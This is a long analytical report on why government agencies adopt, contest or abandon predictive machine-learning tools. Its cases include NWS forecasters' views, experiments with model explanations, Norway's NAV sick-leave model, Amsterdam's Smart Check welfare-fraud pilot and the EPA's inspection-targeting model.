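*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) analysed 29 interviews. Sixteen were the ones just described, and the other 13, conducted between December 2022 and July 2023, were about a prototype for coastal fog. Because the two studies share 16 interviews, they don't independently confirm each other.

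The researchers randomly chose 17 forecasters to see the prototype labelled as AI or machine learning. The other 12 saw it described as "new guidance" (forecasters call a model's output "guidance") and learned only at the end that it was AI. None of the 12 said this made them think less of it. Several didn't mind how a product worked as long as it performed well. Others wanted to know more about the training data, and some became more enthusiastic. One said they would probably assume a machine-learning product was better, but suspected this was the wrong way to think.

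This was a weak test of the label because several of the 12 guessed that the product was AI from the description's mention of a neural network, and because the result is based on what they said when asked directly. Cains and colleagues compared the two versions among their 16 forecasters and found no meaningful difference, but with groups of ten and six, they could have detected only a large one.

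The choice of term still mattered a little to the forecasters. Most preferred "machine learning", and only one of the 29 preferred "artificial intelligence", which several associated with films and alarming news stories.

Their main technical worry was that a model would miss rare and extreme events because its training data contained so few of them. They also worried that people would rely on a model in conditions it wasn't trained for, that its forecasts would change erratically from one run to the next, and that some colleagues would find it too opaque. Many feared that AI would replace forecasters or push them out of the process, though they said they would use whatever helped them protect the public.

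Some of their hopes rested on misunderstandings. Several thought a model would keep learning from its mistakes, but most models change only if somebody retrains them. One expected a model to be free of human bias. Developers could correct both ideas by briefly describing how they trained the model, without having to explain individual forecasts.

Wirz and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters opposed to new tools may have declined to take part or kept their objections to themselves. In the later interviews, people had more hands-on experience with AI and expressed more reservations. Attitudes may have changed again since July 2023.

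### Do explanations improve decisions?

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested model explanations on three fraud analysts doing their normal work of reviewing purchases for a large online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves purchases with low risk scores and rejects those with very high ones, so the analysts mostly see the uncertain cases, about 15% of which are fraudulent. An analyst can approve a purchase, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague.

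The analysts reviewed 500 past purchases under each of seven conditions. They worked first without the model's score, then with it, and then with the score plus a list of six inputs. In three conditions, the list was a genuine explanation produced by SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model around the case being reviewed) or TreeInterpreter (which traces how the model's decision trees arrived at the score). In the other two, the list contained randomly chosen inputs or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase, for comparison.

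They measured the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose to wrong decisions. After consulting the analysts, they assumed that approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value, and that blocking a genuine one costs 0.8 times its value in lost current and future sales.

| What the analysts saw | Average time | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 79 seconds | 9.5% |
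| Details and score | 51 seconds | 8.9% |
| Details, score and SHAP | 67 seconds | 9.7% |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 66 seconds | 10.0% |
| Details, score and LIME | 58 seconds | 11.6% |
| Details, score and random inputs | 56 seconds | 9.0% |
| Details, score and irrelevant inputs | 62 seconds | 9.7% |

The score made the analysts faster, mainly because they passed fewer cases to senior colleagues. The share of cases passed on fell from 5.9% to 2.2%. Each counts as an extra ten minutes, so this drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per case. SHAP and TreeInterpreter explanations slowed the analysts down again, and the differences in lost revenue were not statistically significant. Yet the analysts felt sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

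Explanations had helped more in an earlier experiment with the same three analysts. The score made the analysts faster but much less accurate, and explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. But half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, far more than the analysts normally see, and the researchers counted all errors equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that these choices may explain the different result.

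Their own study included only three analysts at one company, who can't represent inspectors or social workers, and explanations might be more useful for cases where the model is less uncertain. The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the time they saved when the score was introduced, but it can't explain why they slowed down afterwards.

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with public officials, which ran at an employment service in the European Union from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors at six job centres used a model that predicts whether a newly unemployed person will still be out of work a year later. The 77 counsellors at three centres saw the risk score and a rating of low, medium or high. The 79 at the other three also saw the six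 factors that SHAP ranked highest. All the counsellors could overrule the model.

The counsellors tended to believe that a college education protects people from long-term unemployment, but the model associated it with higher risk. The researchers examined 5,728 high-risk ratings and later checked who had found work. Counsellors who saw the list of factors were right less often than those who didn't. After adjusting for the risk score and the time of year, the gap was about 14 percentage points when college education was on the list and about 3.5 points when it wasn't. Most of the additional loss in accuracy came from counsellors overruling the model.

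The list may have drawn the counsellors' attention to the one factor they disagreed with and away from everything else. Some of the gap could reflect differences between the offices, since the researchers randomised six centres rather than individual counsellors. In other circumstances the counsellors' belief might have been right, and overruling the model would have helped. According to the 2022 paper on the same experiment, counsellors became relatively more confident when the listed factors matched what they already believed.

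Dutch police officers also judged advice by whether it matched their own views. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 officers advice from a mock AI system and asked where they would go to intercept fleeing suspects. The officers' trust in advice that fitted professional intuition averaged about 5.3 on a seven-point scale, with or without a reason. When the advice went against intuition, their trust averaged 4.7 without a reason and 5.0 with one. Matching intuition had a statistically significant effect on trust, but explanations did not. The reasons were only about a sentence long, so fuller explanations might have had more effect.

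Newer tests are similarly discouraging. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues tested explanations using text, pictures or both on 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public. Combining text and pictures raised the officers' trust but didn't lead to better decisions. The 12 officers were spread over four conditions, so the result for professionals is only suggestive.

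*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found small and mixed changes in people's decisions after they saw explanations of a model's predictions about business processes. Some participants, whom the researchers had led to believe the model was accurate, at first agreed with an average of 3.59 of its four predictions, although two were wrong. After they read an explanation of what would have changed each prediction, the average was 3.41.

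### Does a lack of interpretability block adoption?

For some people, good test results are not enough to trust a model. One forecaster told Wirz and colleagues that such results are useful but that it is hard to trust a model without "a bit of a peek under the hood". The forecaster also said that colleagues trusted an existing forecasting product more once they could see its ingredients.

But that forecaster mainly asked for a list of ingredients, which developers can provide without simplifying the model or computing SHAP values. Of the topics that all 16 forecasters read about, test results raised trust among the most forecasters, and several of the 29 cared more about performance than about how a product worked. Seeing a correct prediction likewise made American fire managers more willing to reuse their dashboard. Developers with limited time should probably start by showing how the model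 performs in local conditions and when it fails, and describing its data. The experiments give little reason to expect that listing each input's contribution to a prediction will improve decisions.

None of these interviews and experiments followed a model until an agency adopted or rejected it, so they can't show how often a lack of interpretability was the deciding factor. Forecasters can also judge performance unusually well, because they find out within a day or two whether the storm came. A social worker may wait months to learn what happened to a child, and may never learn what would have happened if she had decided differently. Officials who can't check a score against outcomes have more reason to want to know how the model arrived at it, and a simple points score would let them see that.

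## Legal, fairness and public objections that stop a tool

An agency may be unable to use a model even if it predicts well, runs on live data and makes sense to staff. European privacy law requires a legal basis for each new use of personal data, and people affected by a decision can often demand reasons. The model may also make more mistakes about one group than another, and politicians or the people it scores may object to using a model at all. Norway's welfare agency had problems with the legal basis. Amsterdam's privacy advisers approved a welfare-fraud model, but the city later dropped it over fairness.

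### A law that covers using a model but not training it

NAV, the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration, follows up employees on long sick leave. Before an absence passes 26 weeks, it must hold a meeting with the employee, the employer and the doctor, unless the meeting is obviously unnecessary. NAV has to decide whether to hold the meeting in week 17, when nobody knows whether the employee will be well by week 26. It suspected that many of these meetings wasted everyone's time, so it built a model to predict how long an absence will last. Advisers would see the prediction with three factors that pointed to a longer absence and three that pointed to a shorter one, and then decide themselves.

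The tool was almost ready when NAV took it to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority's sandbox, a programme in which the regulator works through legal questions with an organisation and gives non-binding advice. The regulator published the conclusions in *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022). The GDPR, the European privacy regulation that Norway also applies, lets a public body process personal data to exercise its official authority only if it also has a basis in national law. The more intrusive the processing, the clearer that law must be. NAV relied on provisions that let it collect information for its duties and require it to examine each case properly.

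The authority thought these provisions could cover running the model on an employee whose meeting NAV has to decide about, but doubted that they covered training it. To train the model, NAV would use the diagnoses, absence histories and sick-note comments of many people who were no longer on sick leave and had no meeting to decide about. Because NAV could lawfully use the model only if it had lawfully developed it, the doubt about training the model also applied to using it.

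Other agencies are likely to face the same problem. Training an algorithm requires thousands of closed case files, not just the one a caseworker opens to settle a case, and the authority observed that lawmakers have seldom written their rules with this use in mind.

### When advice becomes a decision

NAV hoped eventually to automate the invitations. The GDPR generally prohibits decisions without real human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The authority suggested that automatic invitations might break this rule, because an employee who is invited has to attend and could, in the extreme case, lose sick pay by staying away. NAV might lawfully automate decisions not to invite someone, because that employee has no new duty and can still ask for a meeting. This would depend on people being able to use that right in practice, and some may be too unwell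 or too poorly informed to do so.

Even with an adviser in the process, a decision is automated in practice if busy advisers approve whatever the model recommends. The authority therefore wanted NAV to train its advisers and to check whether they were still making their own decisions.

The duty to give reasons also depends on how automated the decision is. If it is fully automated, the agency must give people meaningful information about the logic involved. The regulation's preamble, which isn't binding by itself, adds that people should get an explanation of their own result. The authority favoured giving a meaningful explanation even for advisory predictions, because NAV has so much more power than the people it deals with.

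Privacy law can also hinder testing for discrimination. To find out whether the model makes more mistakes about immigrants, for example, NAV has to know who is an immigrant. Using information that the model already contains is fairly easy to justify, but adding new sensitive information just for the test requires a separate legal assessment. The authority found no complete solution to this conflict between privacy and testing for discrimination.

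### Waiting for legislation

The authority concluded that NAV would need an explicit law if it wanted to develop the model further. A later NAV presentation listed the sandbox as evidence that new areas need legislation. Norwegian lawmakers had already considered a similar law. In a 2020 report, Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, described a proposal to let four pension schemes reuse personal data to test and develop their computer systems. The proposal left the welfare administration's data to be dealt with separately because they were so extensive and varied. Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kommunal- og forvaltningskomiteen om Endringar i bustøttelova*, from the 2025–26 session, deals with a bill to give the state Housing Bank a similar permission.

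It is unclear what became of the sick-leave model. Nav did not mention it in its response to a draft AI law, *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025). In that response, Nav complained that the data protection sandbox was hard to get into and took a lot of work. It also feared that answers from early projects in a new AI sandbox would become fixed rules before anyone properly understood the law. The existing sandbox takes four projects a year, according to *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025), so most agencies will have to settle such questions without it.

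Even an explicit law may not protect a tool from legal challenge. In February 2020 the Hague District Court struck down the Dutch legislation for SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, ruling that the law violated the right to private and family life (OpenGlobalRights, *Hollow rights victories?*).

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted a model to take over the screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. The city expected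 to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that shows how each input affects the score. It used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit applications. They left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which introduced the problem of selective labels. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of the training cases counted as worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened.

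The city gave the journalists the model and ran tests on its confidential data for them. The results for the first version show how much a verdict on fairness depends on the measure:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
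| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. Both can be true because the two groups had different shares of applications that investigators considered faulty. For any group,

wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate = p/(1−p) × w/(1−w) × r

where p is the share of faulty applications, w the share of flags that are wrong, and r the share of faulty applications that the model catches. The city's figures imply that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. Suppose a model caught half of the faulty applications in each group, and a third of its flags were wrong in each group. It would still wrongly flag 22% of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 37% of the non-Dutch ones. As long as p differs, a model that makes mistakes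 can't be equal on all of these measures. And p may itself be biased, since the city admitted that its investigators' labels were partly subjective.

Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row of the table because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly select people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly select people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do, and found that caseworkers tended to make the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

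To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among faulty applications, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. Among sound applications, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and fault in the training data, and the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the two groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong. The gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and everyone else also grew, because the correction dealt only with nationality.

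### What went wrong in the live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model increased the number of investigations rather than reducing it, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

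Lighthouse Reports thinks part of the failure came from a threshold that was too low. The model sent an application to investigators if it scored above 0.56, but faulty applications were much rarer in real life than in the training data. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Chance could have produced some of the gap between men and women. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 72 of the men, or 9%. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 88 women were wrongly flagged. A model with equal error rates for men and women would produce a gap at least that large in nearly one pilot in five. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the model wrongly flagged a much larger share of people.

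According to the city's more favourable account, on its openresearch.amsterdam project page, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that they did, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced them. If it had, the city could only compare the model's results with caseworkers' results on other applications at another time, which might explain the disagreement over which did better.

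Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but he could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot at the end of November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city council backed his decision the following April. The city puts the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

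### The people being scored

In March 2022, more than a year and a half before Groot Wassink's decision, the welfare clients' own representatives had asked the city to end the experiment. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, had first heard about Smart Check in late 2021 and concluded that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, the council argued, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate. It also objected to treating age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control over the city's algorithms.

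The developers responded by dropping age and some other inputs, which improved the model but didn't answer the objection to having a model at all. De Koning thought the council would never have supported the project, because its members feared another scandal. A national system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

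Elected politicians had even less influence on the design. City council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, after years of work. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council instead of asking it to decide. If the city had held that debate in 2019, it might have saved most of the money or given the developers a mandate to continue after a disappointing first pilot.

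### Why agencies cancel systems

Researchers have tried to find out how common such cancellations are. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, a study by the Data Justice Lab, identified 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They did most of the research in 2020. Three systems ended during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after they had gone into use. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition. The reasons overlap, so the numbers add up to more than 61:

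| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
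| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

Doubts about effectiveness came up more than twice as often as the government's own concerns about fairness. Both arose in Amsterdam, where the system would probably have had more defenders if it had clearly saved money or caught more fraud.

The study also shows how long a harmful system can survive once it is running. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which wrongly told thousands of people they had been overpaid benefits, lasted nearly four years despite reviews, lawsuits and press coverage. By contrast, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to evaluate a system for predicting burglaries and other crime during its trial period, and then decided not to adopt it.

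The researchers found their cases by asking experts and searching public documents, so the list favours systems that caused a public argument. A prototype that an agency shelved after a bad backtest would rarely appear. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) shows how much the source of cases matters. The study took 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and also surveyed people who work on AI, in companies as well as government. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91 incidents, and 85% of those systems had already been in use. The survey produced 17 projects that practitioners had abandoned or thought their organisation should have abandoned. Technical and data problems contributed to 14 of these, ethical concerns to three, and legal concerns to one.

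The survey had 28 usable responses, too few for reliable percentages. But the contrast suggests that fairness and legal objections mostly stop systems the public has heard about, while prototypes more often end because of poor data, lack of money or lost interest. An earlier study by Johnson and colleagues, summarised by Chappidi and Singh, examined 40 public cases and described the typical campaign against an algorithm in six stages. It also dealt mainly with systems already in use. Cancellation isn't always final. Malta stopped a video-surveillance programme, but years later appointed a new board to oversee it.

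### The case against deciding by prediction

Some critics think better data and fairness tests can't fix tools that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. Developers defend such tools as accurate, fair and efficient. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, argues that the tools fail by these same standards, and tests the argument on eight of them, including COMPAS, which American courts use to predict reoffending.

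One objection is that an agency can't decide what to do from an accurate prediction alone. NAV's model might correctly predict a long absence that a meeting wouldn't shorten. The Norwegian regulator gave the example of pregnant employees, who may be away for a long time without needing a meeting. Other objections are that the recorded outcome often differs from the one that matters, that the people an agency scores differ from those in its training data, and that much of what happens in a person's life can't be predicted accurately. Technical corrections don't remove unequal performance between groups, people have little chance to contest a score, and they may change their behaviour to get a better one. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

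Several of these objections are empirical claims, and a good field test could show that they don't apply to a particular tool. The objection about contesting a score is different, because making the score more accurate doesn't give people a way to dispute it. The consequences of a mistake also matter. NAV's mistakes would mostly lead to an unnecessary meeting, or to a missed meeting that the employee could still request, while a mistake in a bail decision can put someone in jail.

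The argument doesn't apply to storm warnings, which aren't decisions about individuals, and it fits Smart Check only loosely, since an application is already right or wrong when it arrives. But Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, objected on similar grounds, doubting that a city may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He also pointed out that correcting for nationality could leave a bias against, say, migrant women, and that correcting for that could leave one against migrant women in certain postcodes. *From access and transparency to refusal* goes further and favours rejecting such systems over making them more transparent, on the grounds that transparency leaves unequal power relations in place.

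### Judging caseworkers by the same standard

The usual reply to these objections is that officials still have to make the decisions after a model is stopped. When Smart Check ended, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias the city had not systematically tried to correct.

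The Norwegian Data Protection Authority accepted part of this argument. It noted that people discriminate too, so having an adviser make the final decision doesn't guarantee a fairer result. A model at least lets an agency measure unfairness that is otherwise hidden in thousands of daily decisions. But the regulator added that an unfair model repeats its mistakes on a much larger scale, and that people may find unfair treatment by a machine more intrusive.

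Comparing the model with caseworkers is right when an agency must choose between two ways of screening the same applications. If the model makes fewer mistakes and distributes them no more unequally, rejecting it for being imperfect leaves people worse off. Researchers have made this comparison for racial disparities in child protection. The comparison is less helpful when critics object to the screening itself. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to address its distrust of claimants and the fact that benefits lagged behind the cost of living. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply.

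Holding both methods to the same standard also means correcting caseworkers' bias once it has been measured. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

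## Researchers working inside agencies

Many of the obstacles that stop a model are easier to see from inside an agency than from a university. Staff know which database fields the clerks overwrite, which violations their director cares about and who has to approve a new tool. Some universities therefore send an *embedded researcher*, who works inside the agency but is employed by a university or fellowship. Others send a team for a summer, or run a laboratory that works with several agencies for years. A company may work with a university to turn research into a product, and some agencies hire their own data scientists.

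These arrangements differ most in what happens when the researchers leave. Often one organisation writes the code and another holds the data, and neither may have promised to maintain the tool.

| Arrangement | Example | Who controls the code | Who holds the data | Who maintains the tool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded researcher | University of Chicago at the EPA | The university writes it, for the EPA to host | EPA | Probably the EPA |
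| Summer fellowship | Data Science for Social Good at the EPA | The fellows write it | EPA | Whoever takes over from the fellows |
| Standing university lab | Stanford's RegLab with Santa Clara County | Stanford, which gives the model away | The county | The county handles the legal review, but the search needs little upkeep |
| Industry–university project | Deloitte and the University of Colorado | The partners have to agree on this | Mostly outside sources, such as satellites and social media | The company, if it finds customers |
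| In-house team | The Lab @ DC, in Washington | The city | The city | City staff |

Once a model's code is published, anyone can copy the model, but an agency still needs someone who can run it and current data to run it on.

### A summer project on hazardous waste

American law makes the EPA responsible for tracking hazardous waste from the factory to its final disposal. The agency could visit only about 4% of facilities a year, and it chose them using inspectors' knowledge and government priorities. Data Science for Social Good, a summer fellowship that does data projects for public agencies, tried to improve how the agency chose facilities. The fellowship's *Predictive Enforcement of Pollution and Hazardous Waste Violations* lists three fellows, a mentor and a project manager, with the EPA as their partner.

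The fellows had 15 years of inspection results. Older records existed, but those from before 2000 were unreliable. The fellows also linked data from EPA programmes that had never shared it, so they could check whether a plant that breaks air-pollution rules is more likely to mishandle its waste. EPA staff suggested that facilities that had under-reported their waste might be more likely to commit violations later, and the fellows calculated under-reporting from the reports that facilities file every two years.

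Knowing how inspections work also helped the fellows choose the label. About 30% of inspections found a violation, and 26% of those violations led to formal enforcement. Formal enforcement would have been a better sign of a serious violation, but it came a year and a half after the inspection on average and could take as long as 27 years. A model trained on it would have treated many recent violators as compliant because their cases were still open. The fellows therefore predicted whether an inspector would find any violation and judged the model by its precision at capacity.

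Data Science for Social Good's forecast of the benefits was very optimistic. It projected that better targeting would cut pollution by 960,000 tons a year, compared with 340,000 under existing practice, assuming a cut of 3,000 tons for each formal enforcement. To reach 960,000 tons, inspectors would have to find about 1,230 violations in 1,500 inspections, or more than four for every five visits. The forecast also assumes that the additional violations would be as serious as the ones inspectors already find.

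The fellows called their work a proof of concept and arranged for Urban Labs, a research group at the University of Chicago, to help test it in the field. This arrangement matters more than the forecast, because three fellows working for one summer could not have run a test that lasted several years.

### A good backtest that left officials unconvinced

The EPA's enforcement office and the university's Energy & Environment Lab began working together in early 2015. In June 2017, one of the lab's research fellows moved into EPA headquarters in Washington. *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone, 2018), a set of slides for environmental officials by the lab's faculty director, describes the partnership.

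The lab trained its model on records from 2000 to 2013, used it to predict which facilities would have severe violations in 2014, and compared the predictions with what inspectors had found. The inputs included each facility's location, industry and history under several environmental laws. In this backtest, the facilities the model chose had about 50% more severe violations than those the agency chose.

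Officials remained unconvinced, according to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab's *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*. They had good reason to be cautious. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, a paper on the project, notes that the model's data covered only about 2% of sites, so selective labels could have made the backtest misleading for the rest.

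The lab proposed comparing sites chosen by the EPA with sites chosen using the model. Both sets would come from the same pool of large quantity generators, and inspectors would visit both. Large quantity generators are facilities that produce at least 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, or more than one kilogram of the most dangerous kind. *Are Inspections Going to Waste?* (Meckel, 2019) describes a test that ran for several years, in which the EPA chose half the facilities and the model was used to choose the other half.

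An outside team with a copy of the records could have done the backtest, but the field test required the agency to use a method that its own officials doubted for half of its choices. Having a colleague at headquarters probably made this easier to accept, although nobody has compared the project with a similar one run from a distance. Greenstone also expected the test to make inspectors more confident in the tool before its national release.

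### What the two detection rates imply

In the preliminary results from October 2018, inspectors found severe violations at 22% of the sites that the EPA had chosen and at 40% of those that the model had chosen. The EPA had carried out about 1,190 hazardous-waste inspections in the 2017 fiscal year. Applying the two rates to that number gives

EPA's choices: 1,190 × 0.22 ≈ 262 severe violators

model's choices: 1,190 × 0.40 = 476 severe violators

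The agency would find 214 more severe violators with the same number of visits. Or it could find the original 262 in about 655 visits (262/0.40) and save the other 535.

The real gain is likely to be smaller. The model filled only half of the places in the test, and filling all of them would mean choosing sites further down its list, where the risk is lower. Greenstone also didn't give the number of sites behind the two percentages. If each side had chosen 100, for example, the true gap could plausibly be from 5 to 31 percentage points, or about 60 to 360 extra violators.

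The figure of 1,190 also appears to include many facilities of types not in the test. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026), inspectors made 8,800 visits to large generators from 2020 to 2024, and the EPA led only 8% of them, or about 140 a year. At the rates in the field test, the model would help the EPA find about 25 more severe violators a year on those visits. State agencies made nearly all the other visits, so most of the possible benefit depends on whether they use the model too.

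Later accounts give slightly different gains. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* puts the increase in the detection rate at 79%, while the lab's web pages give 82%, which matches an increase from 22 to 40. Both are well above the 46% gain that the paper reports for the backtest. One likely reason is that in the field the model could also pick risky facilities that the EPA had overlooked.

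### From the field test to national use

The result led the EPA to adopt the model nationwide, according to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab. The agency also set up a National Targeting Center, which offers such models to regional and state regulators. In 2018 the plan had been to add the model to ECHO Gov, the version of the EPA's enforcement database for government users, so that states could consult it when planning inspections.

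The date of the rollout is harder to establish. In October 2022, ACT-IAC's *Enforcement Targeting*, an entry in a list kept by an association of government and industry technologists, still described the tool as a proof of concept and reported a 47% improvement, close to the backtest figure. J-PAL, a research network that funds randomised trials, gave the team a grant in its spring 2023 round, and its *Increasing the Efficiency of Climate and Air Quality Regulation through Machine Learning* describes the model as already in use nationwide. The 2022 entry may have been out of date. If it was current, at least four years passed between the first field results and the rollout.

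Almost every account of this success comes from the partners themselves. The lab produced the slides, the paper and the web pages, and J-PAL was describing projects by the same researchers. They were also seeking new partners and grants, which gave them a reason to present the work favourably. The same is true of most such partnerships, because the people who write about a tool are usually the ones who built it.

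In the National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), lawyers outside the partnership examined the EPA's list of its AI uses for 2025 and found adoption at the agency "much more aspirational than real". But the list did include a tool that ranks large hazardous-waste generators for inspection, the only use the EPA classed as both deployed and high-impact. The agency therefore counts the tool as operational, as the lab does. The entry doesn't show how many inspectors follow the ranking.

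The field test could not answer that question either, because the experiment required inspectors to visit the sites on the model's list, and they might have ignored the list if it had been optional. The researchers now plan a randomised trial with inspectors who enforce the Clean Air Act, described in J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It*, from its winter 2026 funding round. Inspectors would get risk predictions in stages, so that the researchers could compare those who have the predictions with those still waiting. The researchers would use official records and satellite data to measure the effect on inspections and pollution, and would survey inspectors before and after to learn whether the predictions changed what they believe and how they choose sites. The EPA asked for the air-pollution model. The researchers estimate that it could almost double the rate at which inspectors find violations,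 but no field test has confirmed this.

### Too few visits to large waste generators

Even an inspector who follows the list can make only so many visits. The EPA expects inspectors to visit 20% of large generators each year, so that each is visited within five years. In April 2026, the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, found that inspectors had reached only 5,499 of 6,827 (81%) between 2020 and 2024, which Borst (2026), in *Watchdog*, described as about 20% below quota.

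The EPA had allowed part of this shortfall. For at least one of the five years, 15 states had EPA approval to inspect fewer large generators and spend the time on other facilities. These states inspected 65% of their large generators on average. Another 38 states and territories had committed to inspecting all of theirs, but eight of them inspected less than 85%.

Better targeting does not add inspectors, but a lack of staff may not be the only reason some large generators were not visited. The Inspector General did not look into the causes. The 8,800 visits would have been enough to reach every large generator once without repeat visits, but some repeat visits are necessary, and states can't share inspectors.

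The five-year rule also limits what a ranking can add. Suppose a state has 100 large generators, 22 of them with severe violations, and inspects 20 a year. If inspectors go in random order, they find four or five violators a year. If they start at the top of a list that is right 40% of the time, they find eight in the first year. Either way, they will have found the same 22 after visiting all 100, provided the violations last that long. The ranking helps inspectors find violations sooner and decide which sites to revisit, but it raises the total number of violators found mainly in states that can't inspect every facility.

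### A city team whose model failed its field test

The Lab @ DC, a team of researchers on the staff of Washington's city government, built a model to predict where inspectors would find rat burrows (Casey, Wilson and Yokum, 2018, *A Cautionary Tail*). The model failed in the field, even though the team had the city's data and could question the pest controllers whose work it wanted to improve.

When residents report rats to the city's 311 line, inspectors search the whole block. Between August 2015 and August 2017, they found burrows on 46% of these visits. The team wanted to find infested blocks where nobody had called. Because some neighbourhoods use the line more than others, the team left past calls out of the model's inputs. The model relied on conditions that suit rats, such as old buildings, broken alleys and nearby parks. In backtests, inspectors had found burrows at an average of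 about 74 of the 100 blocks that the model ranked highest each month.

The team then had inspectors visit 100 blocks with scores between 0.5 and 0.9, whether or not anybody had called. The last column of the table shows the results for blocks that residents reported during the same six weeks:

| Model's score | Burrows found in the field test | Burrows found after residents' calls |
|---|---|---|
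| 0.5–0.6 | 48% | 56% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 46% | 74% |

The model could rank blocks that residents had complained about, but its ranking was useless for the blocks in the field test. Selective labels are the most likely reason, because the team trained the model only on blocks where somebody had called, even though it had left calls out of the inputs. The field test used code inspectors instead of certified pest controllers, but that probably made little difference. When both groups separately visited 25 of the blocks, the pest controllers found burrows at 16 and the code inspectors at 14.

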